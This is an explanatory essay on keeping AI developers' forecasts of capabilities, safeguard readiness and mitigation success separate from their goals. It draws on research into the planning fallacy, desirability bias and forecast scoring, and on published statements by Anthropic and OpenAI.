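# Keeping AI developers' internal forecasts separate from their goals and targets

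## What forecasts, goals and plans are, and how they get mixed up

A forecast is what someone expects to happen, while a goal, or target, is what someone wants to happen, often by a certain date. Most organisations produce both about the same events, and the two tend to become confused, until everyone claims to expect the date that managers hope for. This problem is awkward for companies that develop advanced AI models. They must estimate when their models will gain dangerous abilities, whether safeguards will be ready by then and whether those safeguards will work, and the people making the estimates usually work for the company that gains or loses by the answer. Separating forecasts from goals means arranging the work so that hopes, bonuses and launch dates do not affect the forecasts.

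### Four kinds of statement

The standard definitions come from OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a section of the forecasting textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos. They define forecasting as predicting the future "as accurately as possible", given all the information available. Goals are what one would like to happen. Planning responds to both by working out which actions would bring the forecast into line with the goal. They add that businesses often confuse the three, and too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. Safety work needs a fourth term, commitment, which is a promise to act in a certain way whatever the forecast turns out to be.

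This invented example includes all four. It is early January, and a developer has a model that could be of real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Before releasing it, the developer wants a filter that detects and blocks requests for that help.

| Kind of statement | In the example | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The filter is ready by 1 March | A change in what the developer wants |
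| Forecast | 40% chance that the filter is ready by 1 March; median date 20 April | New evidence, such as a test result |
| Plan | Six engineers build the filter; outside testers attack it for two weeks in February | A gap between forecast and goal |
| Commitment | The developer will not release the model without the filter | Only an open decision to withdraw the promise |

The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the filter an even chance of being ready. Seven extra weeks add only ten percentage points, which makes sense if readiness depends on the February tests. If the filter fails them, the engineers have to retrain it, which takes until the middle of April at the earliest.

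The entries in the table don't contradict each other. A goal with a 40% chance of success is not dishonest, and an ambitious date can be useful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's published safety goals as "ambitious, yet achievable" and "not hard commitments". The company wants them to work as a "forcing function", a pressure that gets departments to cooperate. Problems arise when someone reads a goal like this as a forecast.

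### What happens when the goal lands in the forecast column

Suppose a manager filling in the project sheet also enters "1 March" as the expected date. The sheet no longer shows the 60% chance of missing that date, so the sales team promises the model to customers for the second week of March. Planning starts from a gap between what a company expects and what it wants, and the sheet shows none, so nobody asks for more engineers. In *Steve Morlidge on Forecasts vs. Budgets*, Morlidge argues that in an unpredictable world there will almost always be such a gap, and that managers who grew up using one number for everything often do not realise that they are destroying the forecast. Many of the biased forecasts he sees come from staff who were told to change a figure because it was not "the right answer".

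Then the filter fails its tests. The commitment was easy to make in January, but keeping it in March means giving up a launch and breaking a promise to customers. The easiest way out is to redefine what counts as "the filter". Nor can anyone learn much from the missed date, because the entry gave no probability and the manager can always say the date was a stretch.

Asking the team for a fresh forecast at that point helps only to a limited extent, because the date on the sheet acts as an anchor, a first number from which people adjust too little. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which estate agents visited a house and then valued it. The agents received the same information except for the listing price, which the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 11%. Agents who saw higher listing prices gave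 higher valuations, but even after hearing the results, they maintained that the listing price had not affected them. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argue that in a large project, the plan is very likely to act as the anchor.

Goals can also get into forecasts without anyone copying them there, because the word "estimate" covers both. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) reports a study in which software developers predicted how long a programming task would take and then explained what their number meant. For 37%, it was the time needed if no unexpected problems came up. Another 27% meant the most likely time, 9% meant a cautious figure that would very probably suffice, and 5% meant the median. The remaining 22% did not know what they had meant, although all of them produced such numbers regularly. A manager who collects these figures in one column cannot tell the best cases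 from the real expectations.

Attaching a probability to each figure easily clears up this confusion. Project managers in several fields write "p50" for the value they think they have a 50% chance of staying within, and "p85" for the value with an 85% chance. They may use the p50 for planning and the p85 for the budget. In the example, 20 April is the p50 date.

### The policies and the estimates in question

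A developer's safety policy sets out how the company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Most contain thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, and California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess theirs. In some cases, a forecast can determine whether a model or company has crossed a threshold. A risk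 report is the developer's published assessment of the risks from its models and how well its safeguards (or "mitigations") contain them. Anthropic's policy calls for one every three to six months.

Three kinds of estimate matter most in these documents. Capability timelines estimate when models will be able to do certain things. Estimates of safety readiness cover whether the necessary mitigations will be in place and working when the developer wants to use a model. Estimates of mitigation success cover whether a safeguard, once in place, will lower the risk. For example, a filter can be ready on time and pass its tests, but a determined attacker may still get past it six months later.

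Anthropic (2026) gives an example of each in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the page that lists its safety goals. The company considers it plausible that, "as soon as early 2027", its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It expects to have met most of the listed goals by then. It writes of its current protections against weapons misuse, "We hope and expect that these measures will remain sufficient".

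"Hope and expect" joins a goal to a forecast, and without a probability a reader cannot tell how much of the sentence is goal and how much is forecast. Readers could misread the target dates on the same page in a similar way. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the target for one stage of a security research project from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it had decided to put the resources into a broader security effort first. It is fine to revise a goal and give a reason, but anyone who had taken 15 May for a forecast and relied on it would have been wrong by months.

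### Four ways to reach the same optimistic number

The team lead in the filter example might report a 90% chance of finishing by 1 March when the evidence supports 40%. She could have arrived at 90% in at least four ways, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

She may want the filter so much that the wish itself raises her estimate of how likely it is. Psychologists call this desirability bias, or wishful thinking, and it is harder to establish than people usually assume. Krizan and Windschitl (2009) point out in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that overoptimism does not prove it, because people can be too hopeful simply from being badly informed. A match between hopes and expectations does not prove it either. A voter who learns that a candidate is thoughtful may both like her and expect her to win for that reason. To isolate the effect of the wish, an experimenter has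 to vary what people want and keep everything else constant. The next section covers how much the stated odds then change. Krizan and Windschitl also reserve the term for outcomes that people do not expect to influence, so it fits imperfectly here. The team lead can work weekends, so her wish may raise the real chance of success as well as the stated one, and the same is true of much of what a developer forecasts about itself.

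The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. It can occur even when people have no special desire for the outcome. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students near the end of their final year when they would hand in their theses. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had guessed. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could". Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them.

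The planning fallacy seems to come from what people think about when they predict. Students who thought aloud while predicting mostly described how the work would go and paid little attention to how earlier work had gone. When they did explain past delays, they blamed outside causes that would not recur. The bias disappeared in an experiment where Buehler and colleagues made people connect their past experience to the new prediction, and observers overestimated how long someone else would take. Wishful thinking can still play some part, since people are probably most ready to explain away the past when they dislike what it implies. But according to Conversable Economist's *The Planning Fallacy or How I Ever Get Anything Done* (2021), the fallacy often occurs even where underestimating carries a penalty, which wishful thinking alone would not easily explain.

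Or she may not believe the 90% at all. Strategic misstatement means giving a forecast you don't believe because it brings an advantage, for example when teams with early dates get more computing power. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues quote a planner of British transport projects who said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs," and explained that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Their best evidence that incentives drive this comes from comparing rail with road. Rail projects typically compete with one another for grants, while road funding tends to come as a block. In a study of 234 projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were reported as a main cause of inaccurate traffic figures for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. The comparison is imperfect because planners build roads more often and so have more chances to learn.

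Finally, she may have reasoned well from poor information. Anthropic (2026), in the published history of its policy, records an admission from October 2024 that the company's techniques could not yet confidently predict the sixfold safety margin an earlier version had called for as models scaled up, so it relied on observation and rough guesses. Such guesses can be wrong without any wishful thinking. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, so a long run of overly hopeful forecasts is a reason to suspect one of the other causes, though not proof. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that a project is much more likely to start if someone has underestimated the work, and that estimates can be checked only against finished work. Even unbiased estimators will therefore look optimistic if one examines only the projects that went ahead.

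The diagnosis matters because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. The outside view, which means forecasting a case from how similar past cases turned out, addresses the planning fallacy. Someone who misstates a forecast on purpose already knows about the past cases, so the remedy is to change what she gains by it, through accountability, outside scrutiny and different incentives. When a forecast reflects a wish, the obvious step is to ask someone who does not share that wish. When information is poor, the remedy is more testing and, until the results come in, a wider range. A careless remedy can also do harm. A manager who offers a bonus for speed on a late project may simply get a more optimistic forecast. In an experiment with a paper-folding task that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people who could earn money by being among the fastest predicted shorter times than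 the others but took about as long.

In practice the causes overlap, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that it is often difficult to tell honest delusion from deception. They suggest looking at how well forecasters can learn from frequent, clear results and whether they gain by being accurate. Weather forecasters have both advantages, and their forecasts tend to be unbiased. The largest errors come where both are missing. A developer forecasting the first safeguard of its kind, when a launch depends on the forecast, largely lacks both advantages.

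### Calibration and the Brier score

Weather forecasters learn because they can compare the probabilities they stated with the results. Calibration is how closely the two match. For example, about 40% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 40% chance should happen. A single outcome is little evidence of calibration, so if the filter is ready on 1 March, that doesn't make the 40% forecast wrong.

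The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the accuracy of a set of forecasts. It is the mean of (p − o)², where p is the probability stated in each forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the developer sets target dates for five safeguards and meets two of them. A forecaster who gave each a 40% chance of arriving on time gets a Brier score (lower is better) of (2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 5 = 0.24. A manager who copied the targets into the forecast column in effect gave each a 100% chance, and scores (2 × 0² + 3 × 1²) / 5 = 0.60. The forecaster was perfectly calibrated but barely beat the 0.25 she would have scored by giving every safeguard 50%, because she could not tell the safeguards that would be late from those that would not. A colleague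 who gave 80% to the two that arrived on time and 20% to the other three would have scored 0.04.

Under this formula, a forecaster also gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes the chance is q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. With a belief of 40%, reporting 40% gives an expected score of 0.24 and reporting 90% gives 0.49. But this ensures honest reporting only if the score is all she cares about. A team lead who has to report 90% to get extra computing power may willingly accept the worse score.

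## How far wanting an outcome raises its estimated likelihood

The team lead in the filter example reported a 90% chance of finishing on time when the evidence supported 40%, and one suspected cause was that she badly wanted the filter. Psychologists have run experiments since the 1950s on whether wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely, and the evidence is mixed. People who have to answer yes or no predict the outcome they want much more often than they otherwise would, but those who give a probability usually show a small effect or none. The effect tends to grow when the evidence is vague or evenly balanced, and neither feedback nor payment for accuracy has reliably removed it.

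### Why hopeful supporters are weak evidence

Supporters usually expect their own side to win. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a 2007 research review by Krizan and Windschitl, cites the American election of 1932, when 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's expected their candidate to win. In a study of more than 1,000 soccer fans, 93% predicted that their own team would win. Professional investment managers also tend to expect the outcomes they prefer.

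These figures can't show that the hope caused the expectation, just as we can't tell this about the voter who both likes a thoughtful candidate and expects her to win. Expectation can also cause hope, as when people come to prefer the candidate they already expect to win. Krizan and Windschitl therefore counted only experiments in which researchers varied what people wanted and participants had no control over the outcome. They found 17 reports, most about games of chance.

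### The card experiments

Most of these experiments follow one that Marks ran with children in 1951. She showed them packs of cards and told them what share were picture cards, from 10% to 90%. Before each draw, she asked whether they really believed they would pick a picture. A picture card won them a point with some packs and lost them a point with others. When 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected to pick one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller gap. Across all his packs, 61% expected a marked card when it would win them points, and 48% did when it would lose them points.

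Rotter objected in 1954 that participants in such experiments had no reason to separate what they expected from what they hoped for, because wrong answers carried no penalty. Later researchers stressed accuracy in the instructions or paid participants for it, and still found the effect.

To combine the results, Krizan and Windschitl used an odds ratio, which compares the odds that people predict a card when they want it with the odds when they don't. A ratio of 1 would mean the wish made no difference. The average was 2.26, which they class as moderate. At that ratio, if half of a group predicted a card when they didn't want it, about 69% would predict it when they did. The ratio was 2.09 with accuracy incentives and 2.31 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratio was highest, at 4.26, for packs in which exactly half the cards were marked, but the differences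 between packs were not statistically significant.

### Predictions move more than probabilities

Asking for a probability gave a very different result. The table shows the review's averages. For likelihood judgments, these are standardised differences, the gap between two groups' average answers in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Type of event | Yes-or-no predictions | Likelihood judgments |
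|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Odds ratio 2.26 (841 people) | 0.01 (286 people) |
| Contests and other events not decided by pure chance | No experiments found | 0.20 (409 people) |

In games of chance, wanting a card had on average no effect on how likely people said it was, and in half of the individual results people rated the outcome they wanted as less likely. This may be because people who have just heard that half the cards are marked can repeat "50%", whatever they hope. The contests are more informative because nobody supplied the odds, but there were few of them. The average of 0.20 leaves out two experiments that found no significant effect but were reported in too little detail to calculate one, so the true figure is probably lower.

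Much of the sceptical evidence comes from Bar-Hillel and Budescu's 1995 paper, "The elusive wishful thinking effect". In four of their experiments, as Krizan and Windschitl describe them, people judged the chance that a random draw would produce a certain colour. Money depended on the colour drawn, and the most accurate participant won a prize. Two of the experiments showed no significant effect, and in the other two people rated the colour they wanted as somewhat less likely. Bar-Hillel and Budescu then tried events without obvious odds. People who imagined owning shares in one of two firms bidding for a contract did not rate that firm's chances any higher. People did rate the firm they wanted to win as slightly more likely to succeed when a real ticket for a $75 lottery depended on the result. A lottery ticket that depended on whether the Dow Jones index would move by at least 20 points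 in a week made no difference, although a $20 prize for the most accurate answer may have suppressed the effect.

Price put people into two arbitrary teams for a darts contest, and members of each team rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In an experiment by Klein, people could win $15 if a particular contestant won a ten-round estimation game. The prize did not affect their estimates until they learned who had won the first round, which suggests that wanting an outcome affects estimates only when people have some evidence to go on. Krizan and Windschitl's trivia contest produced no overall effect. People were too optimistic about their teammate in easy categories such as fast-food chains and too pessimistic in hard ones such as baroque music.

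### Guessing in the direction of a wish

Wanting an outcome can change people's predictions without changing their probability estimates. This is odd, because anyone who gives an event a 40% chance should predict that it won't happen. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) proposes a "biased-guessing" account. On this account, people judge the odds realistically, but a single prediction about a random draw feels like a guess, so they guess the outcome they want. If four cards in ten are marked, predicting a marked card will still be right 40% of the time.

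There were several rival explanations. Participants may have picked up the desired answer from the experimenter's tone of voice. They may have seen "4 out of 10" as a bigger number when they wanted the card. Or they may have needed less evidence to predict something pleasant than something unpleasant.

To keep the experimenter's tone of voice from influencing predictions, the researchers had a computer tell participants what each card was worth, out of the experimenter's sight. Fifteen students predicted draws from 30 decks of ten cards, earning 25 cents for each correct prediction. They predicted a given card 69% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50% when it was worth nothing and 38% when it would cost them a dollar. Careless experimenters therefore could not fully explain the effect.

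Trivia questions helped to separate the other explanations. Participants predicted, for example, whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and won or lost a dollar depending on the true answer, regardless of their prediction. If people inflate the evidence for what they want, or settle for less of it, they should be able to do so at least as easily with trivia as with a deck of cards. But the gap between wanted and unwanted answers was only 5.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, compared with 26 points in the card version. People who think the whale is probably louder can't comfortably answer "lion", even when they would win a dollar if that were the true answer.

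The bias returned when the researchers added questions that were almost impossible to answer, such as whether Paris got its first police force in 1667 or 1676. Participants chose an answer 48% of the time when they wanted it to be true and 31% of the time when they wanted it to be false. This fits the guessing account, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the bias was not reliably larger on these questions than on the ordinary ones in the same experiment. When participants later gave probabilities for all the answers, their wishes had no detectable effect on those probabilities.

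### Ball games, races and toy cars

These experiments don't show what happens with real events, where nobody supplies the odds. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, showed 269 students six minutes of a close college basketball game. A coin flip decided which team each student would support, and students got a candy bar if their team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but trailed by one point. The researchers then asked half the students which team would win and the other half which team was more likely to win. The two questions are logically equivalent, and both offered only two answers. Among students asked which team would win, 75% chose their own, compared with 49% of those asked which team was more likely to win.

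A second set of experiments used an obstacle race in which one runner held a steady lead over another. Among students who supported the trailing runner, 82% predicted that he would win, but only 44% said he was more likely to win. The wording made little difference among supporters of the leader, because the evidence already favored the runner they wanted to win. Across both groups, 68% said their own runner was more likely to win, still clearly more than half, so asking about likelihood reduced the bias but did not remove it. The students also gave percentages afterwards, and wanting a runner to win raised those too, which had not happened in the basketball study.

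Park and colleagues think people hear "who will win?" as a request for a hunch and "who is more likely to win?" as a request to weigh the evidence. When they asked 101 people to rate the two questions on a five-point scale from assessment to hunch, the prediction question averaged 3.34 and the likelihood question 2.88. This modest difference helps to explain why the bias was smaller for the likelihood question even when both questions had only two possible answers. The original guessing account did not predict that result, because it attributed the gap to the finer scale on which people usually give likelihoods.

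Experts can also give predictions that contradict their own probabilities. Park and colleagues describe research by Milkov (2020) in which many expert forecasters predicted success for oil exploration wells that they gave less than a 30% chance of succeeding. The research did not vary what the experts wanted, so desire may not have caused the contradiction. Even so, a manager who asked them only for a yes or a no would have heard "yes" about wells they thought would probably fail.

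The effect also depends on how strongly the evidence favours one outcome. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues had 53 students examine pairs of toy cars, predict which would win and then watch the race. Each student belonged to the yellow or the blue team and earned points towards a snack when that team's car won. When the two cars looked equally fast, the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75% of the time and the blue team 43%, a gap of 32 percentage points. The gap fell to 8 points when the blue car looked clearly faster and to 3 when the yellow car did.

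The same team found that the bias did not grow on a track full of bumps and posts, even when they added more obstacles. They had expected it to grow because luck played a larger part there, which should have made a prediction feel more like a guess. In a computer game in which two robots competed to find the most squares of one colour, luck increased the bias slightly, but the bias was also present when luck played no part. Pooling the studies, they found a large overall effect of wanting an outcome (1.11 standard deviations), a smaller but reliable increase in the bias when the evidence was evenly balanced (0.35), and no reliable effect of luck. Biased guessing may still explain the card results, but people evidently also tend to predict what they want when the outcome doesn't depend on chance.

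### Feedback and payment for accuracy

*Hope Over Experience: Desirability and the Persistence of Optimism* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) tested whether people lose the bias once they see how often it misleads them. Fans of American football predicted the winner and margin of every professional game in the 17-week 2008 season. The results came within days and were unambiguous. Each week a fan could earn $3.50, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in the predicted margins. The week's best forecaster received a $50 gift card and a mention on the study's website.

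The 386 fans who completed at least 14 weeks picked their favourite team to win 77% of the time in the first week. This gradually fell to 63% by the middle of the season, then rose to about 70% by the end, leaving the fans as optimistic after four months of feedback as they had been after four weeks. They picked other teams to win about half the time, as they should have.

The fans did, however, get better over the season at telling which games their favourite team would win, and they improved less with the teams they cared less about. To explain how this improvement can coexist with a lasting bias, Massey and colleagues compare two weather forecasters in a town where the temperature averages 50°F. One predicts 50°F every day, which is right on average but doesn't distinguish warm days from cold ones. The other distinguishes them correctly but predicts 10 degrees too high. The fans became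 more like the second forecaster. Experience gave them better information, which they could also use to justify what they hoped for.

The researchers did not assign fans to teams, so they had to use statistics to rule out other explanations. After adjusting for bookmakers' odds, team quality and how well each fan knew the teams, they found that fans were still about 16 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their own favourite. The bias was stronger in weeks when fans particularly wanted their team to win, and it was largest when the teams were evenly matched. If neutral fans would have picked a team half the time, its own fans picked it about 70% of the time.

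Massey and colleagues argue that the fans believed these predictions and were not just being loyal, because loyalty would not vary with the week or with how close the game looked, and because being loyal cost them money. This is a reasonable argument, but their analysis is based on which team fans picked, and that kind of question brings out the bias most strongly. It does not show how far the fans' probabilities would have moved.

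*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) tested forecasts that are closer to the kind of number that appears in a project plan. Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to forecast the price at a later date. He randomly assigned them to be "Farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, or "Bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy, designed so that participants maximized their expected bonus by reporting what they believed. Cautious participants even had a reason to forecast against their wishes, so that the bonus would make up for a bad price. Farmers' forecasts were nevertheless £452 higher on average than Bakers'. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than 4% of the £12,000 range within which prices could fall.

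Mayraz then raised the largest possible accuracy bonus from £1 to £2 and £5. If people trade accuracy for a pleasant belief, a larger bonus should make them more careful. The estimated bias instead rose from £298 to £569 and £645, although the increase may be chance. The bias was larger when people were more uncertain, at £635 for charts they found hard to read and £269 for the rest. Participants who were more confident in their forecasts seemed more biased, but that result was statistically weak.

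In all of these experiments the participants hoped to win something, whereas much of safety work is about avoiding harm. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people had to identify patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were less likely to identify a pattern correctly when it was threatening, and this effect was larger when the pattern was ambiguous. The effect disappeared when the patterns could bring a gain instead. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that negative emotions such as anxiety are an important driver of wishful thinking. That can't be the whole explanation, since the students with the candy bars and the toy cars had nothing to fear. The participants in the 2024 experiments were also recognising something in front of them, which is closer to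 reading a test result than to forecasting a date.

Higher payments for accuracy helped Engelmann's participants only when thinking harder could make the pattern clearer. This may explain why payment didn't help Mayraz's students, who couldn't learn what a price would do next by studying its chart for longer. The explanation fits the football fans less well, because they learned more over the season. A few results suggest that payment can work. In a 1965 experiment in which people judged the chance that a light would flash, those offered a cash reward for accuracy showed no significant bias, while those without one did. Overall, though, there is little evidence that accuracy bonuses alone keep wishes out of forecasts.

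In the first toy car experiments, students also remained biased despite immediate feedback: they watched each race right after predicting it. The bias was smaller in a later version, in which students made all their predictions before any race had counted.

### When the forecaster can affect the result

In all of the experiments above, people could not influence the outcome. But wanting an outcome can also make it more likely, as when the team lead works weekends to achieve it. In such cases, an experimenter can't call a more hopeful forecast biased without knowing how much the extra effort helped.

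The study of students' theses can't show how much of the planning fallacy comes from wishing, because nobody varied how much the students wanted to finish. The paper-folding experiment comes closer to testing this, because the researchers varied the reward for speed. The reward changed participants' forecasts much more than it changed how fast they worked. A team with a bonus for an early launch is in a similar position, though it may have months to make its forecast come true, while folding paper takes minutes.

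### What carries over to an AI developer

None of these experiments took place at a company that develops AI, so any conclusion about such companies is extrapolated, mostly from students and sports fans. But some of the conditions that increased the bias are easy to find at these companies.

AI developers' work requires yes-or-no judgments, such as whether the model has crossed the threshold or whether the filter will be ready by 1 March. If the filter has a 40% chance of being ready, it is like the runner in second place, whose supporters mostly said he would win even though fewer than half said he was more likely to win. If a manager asks the team lead "Will it be ready?", she may say yes in good faith, though she might well have said 40% if he had asked for a probability. The manager writes down "yes" whether her belief has changed or only her answer.

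The evidence is often vague as well. A developer can test a filter against the attacks its testers think of, but not against attacks invented next year, and the first safeguard of its kind has no earlier cases to compare it with. If the filter fails nearly all its tests, the experiments suggest that wishes will barely change the forecast, just as hardly anyone backed the obviously slower car. Wishes bias the forecast most when the test results are about even, or when one early success gives people a reason for optimism. Mayraz points out that better information should therefore reduce the bias along with the uncertainty. He also treats lasting disagreement among informed experts as a sign of uncertainty that nobody can remove. Experts disagree widely about when AI systems will reach particular abilities, so by his reasoning wishes could bias forecasts of capability timelines a lot.

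In Price's darts contest, one of the clearer cases of wishful thinking, being on a team changed the stated probability by 3 to 10 percentage points. A shift of that size would raise a 40% estimate to between 43% and 50%. If wishes act about as strongly inside a company as in the laboratory, a 50-point gap, such as an estimate of 90% instead of 40%, probably has other causes too, such as the planning fallacy or deliberate misstatement.

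Participants in these experiments stood to gain only candy bars, lottery tickets or a few pounds. Massey and colleagues suspect that weak incentives explain why so many laboratory studies found no bias. The fans in their own study, who cared a great deal, were strongly biased. Mayraz ran two sessions in which the price mattered half as much to participants. The bias was about half as large, but he had too few participants to distinguish this difference from chance. A launch that could decide a company's revenue for the year is far outside the range that anyone has tested. High stakes might strengthen the wish, but they might also lead people to gather better evidence.

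Long horizons are untested too. Participants learned the outcome within minutes, or at most about a week, while a forecast of what AI systems will do in three years can go unchecked for a long time. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people hold back their wishes when they know someone will check their answer against the result. If they are right, people hold back less when making distant forecasts, and the short experiments understate the problem. Participants also answered alone, whereas a developer's forecast usually passes through meetings and managers, which could cancel out individual wishes or, if everyone wants the same launch, reinforce them.

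Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Experimenters give each participant one simple wish, but someone who works on safeguards may want the launch to go ahead and also dread having approved a dangerous model. Engelmann's results suggest that people who dread something become worse at seeing it. But Park and colleagues cite several studies, including Vosgerau (2010), which suggest that forecasts can lean towards pessimism, often when too much optimism would do more harm than too little. Approving a dangerous model is such a case, so a safety team might overestimate a risk that a product team underestimates.

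## Listing a developer's estimates and who wants which answer

A developer needs to list the estimates its decisions depend on and note which way the people involved would like each one to come out. Lowering every forecast won't fix the errors if a product team and a safety team can misjudge the same model in opposite directions.

### Making the inventory

The easiest way to list a developer's estimates is to start from its decisions. The developer in the filter example must decide whether to release the model, how many engineers to assign to the filter and what to promise customers. Under each decision, someone lists the estimates that could change it. Some don't look like estimates, such as a launch date that assumes the filter will be finished by then.

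Each entry is then labelled as a forecast, goal, plan or commitment. When the label isn't obvious, it helps to ask what would make the owner change the entry. A date that would stay at 1 March even after a failed test in February is a goal. A phrase that joins two kinds of statement, such as Anthropic's "hope and expect", needs two entries, with a probability or range for the forecast.

The inventory also lists who made each estimate and anyone who changed it later. Listing only a department is too vague, since the people in it may want different things.

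Finally, the inventory records which answer each party wants. People can have a stake in the event, in the forecast or in both. The team lead hopes the filter will be ready, and she also gets more computing power if she forecasts that it will be. If the developer gave the extra computing power to struggling teams instead, she would still want the filter to be ready but would gain by forecasting a delay.

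This table works through one invented example of each of the three kinds of estimate.

| Estimate | Label and maker | Who gains from "soon" or "yes" | Who gains from "later" or "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability timeline: 30% chance that models can do most of a researcher's work by the end of next year | Forecast, by the research director | Fundraisers and recruiters; staff who joined for the mission; policy staff who want the government to act quickly | Managers who must pay for safeguards once a model crosses a threshold; lobbyists who oppose new rules |
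| Safety readiness: filter ready by 1 March | Goal entered as a forecast, by the project manager | The sales team, which has promised the model to customers; the team lead, who gets computing power | Engineers who want more staff or more time |
| Mitigation success: 70% chance that no attacker gets past the filter in its first six months | Forecast, by the engineers who built the filter | The launch manager; the same engineers | Outside testers who make their names by breaking safeguards; safety staff whose budget grows with the risk; critics of the company |

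These are typical interests, but a particular engineer may care more about being right than about the launch. Having a stake in a forecast also doesn't make it wrong. An alarming number may get a safety researcher more staff and still be correct.

A developer can use the inventory to decide which estimates to protect most. An estimate most needs protection when the people making it gain from one answer, the evidence is evenly balanced and a mistake would be hard to undo. In the table, the estimate of the filter's resistance to attack best fits these conditions. The filter's own builders made the estimate, nobody can test the filter against attacks that don't exist yet, and the developer can't take back help that an attacker has already received.

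### One company, two audiences

Capabilities that arrive early are good news for a developer's investors, but they can also trigger burdensome requirements under its safety policy. A developer may therefore want to stress a technology's dangers to one audience and play them down to another.

In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) asked for government testing of AI models, tighter controls on chip exports and better security at AI companies. Danger and urgency both strengthened the case for these measures, and the company reported "concerning improvements" in its newest model's capacity to support some aspects of biological weapons development. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for potential buyers of its shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot"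 in the prospectus and mentioned existential risk only briefly, although its core business plan is to have AI improve AI.

Both documents may be accurate, since neither has to cover everything. But for each estimate taken from them, the inventory should include whom Anthropic was addressing and what it was asking for.

### OpenAI's dated research goals

Public statements about capability timelines are useful for practising labelling, because one statement often contains several kinds of claim. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI said it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher that could deliver larger projects by itself by March 2028 (OpenAI, 2025).

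Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, introduced the dates as "our internal goals and goal timelines". He said the company currently planned and organised around them, but might be quite wrong about them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then called it "plausible" that OpenAI would meet them, and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." Within a few minutes, the two had presented the same dates as goals, as the basis of a plan and as something close to a forecast. Nobody can score Altman's statement as a forecast, because "plausible" could mean a 20% chance or an 80% chance.

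Altman was clearer in a post the next day, which *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had "set internal goals" and that "we may totally fail at this goal".

News coverage differed on whether OpenAI's dates were goals or predictions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) kept the word "goal" and Altman's warning. The Information's *How Realistic is OpenAI's 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?* (2025) described a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki of what OpenAI "expects" to have. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) quoted Altman calling the 2028 date a goal, but its headline read "AI research interns by 2026, full-blown AGI researchers by 2028". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people at most mental work. Altman had said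 on the livestream that he preferred a dated goal because the term AGI had become overloaded.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, it had used less agent effort than human labour. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* attributed the claim to the company and described the 2028 date as something the company "hopes" for.

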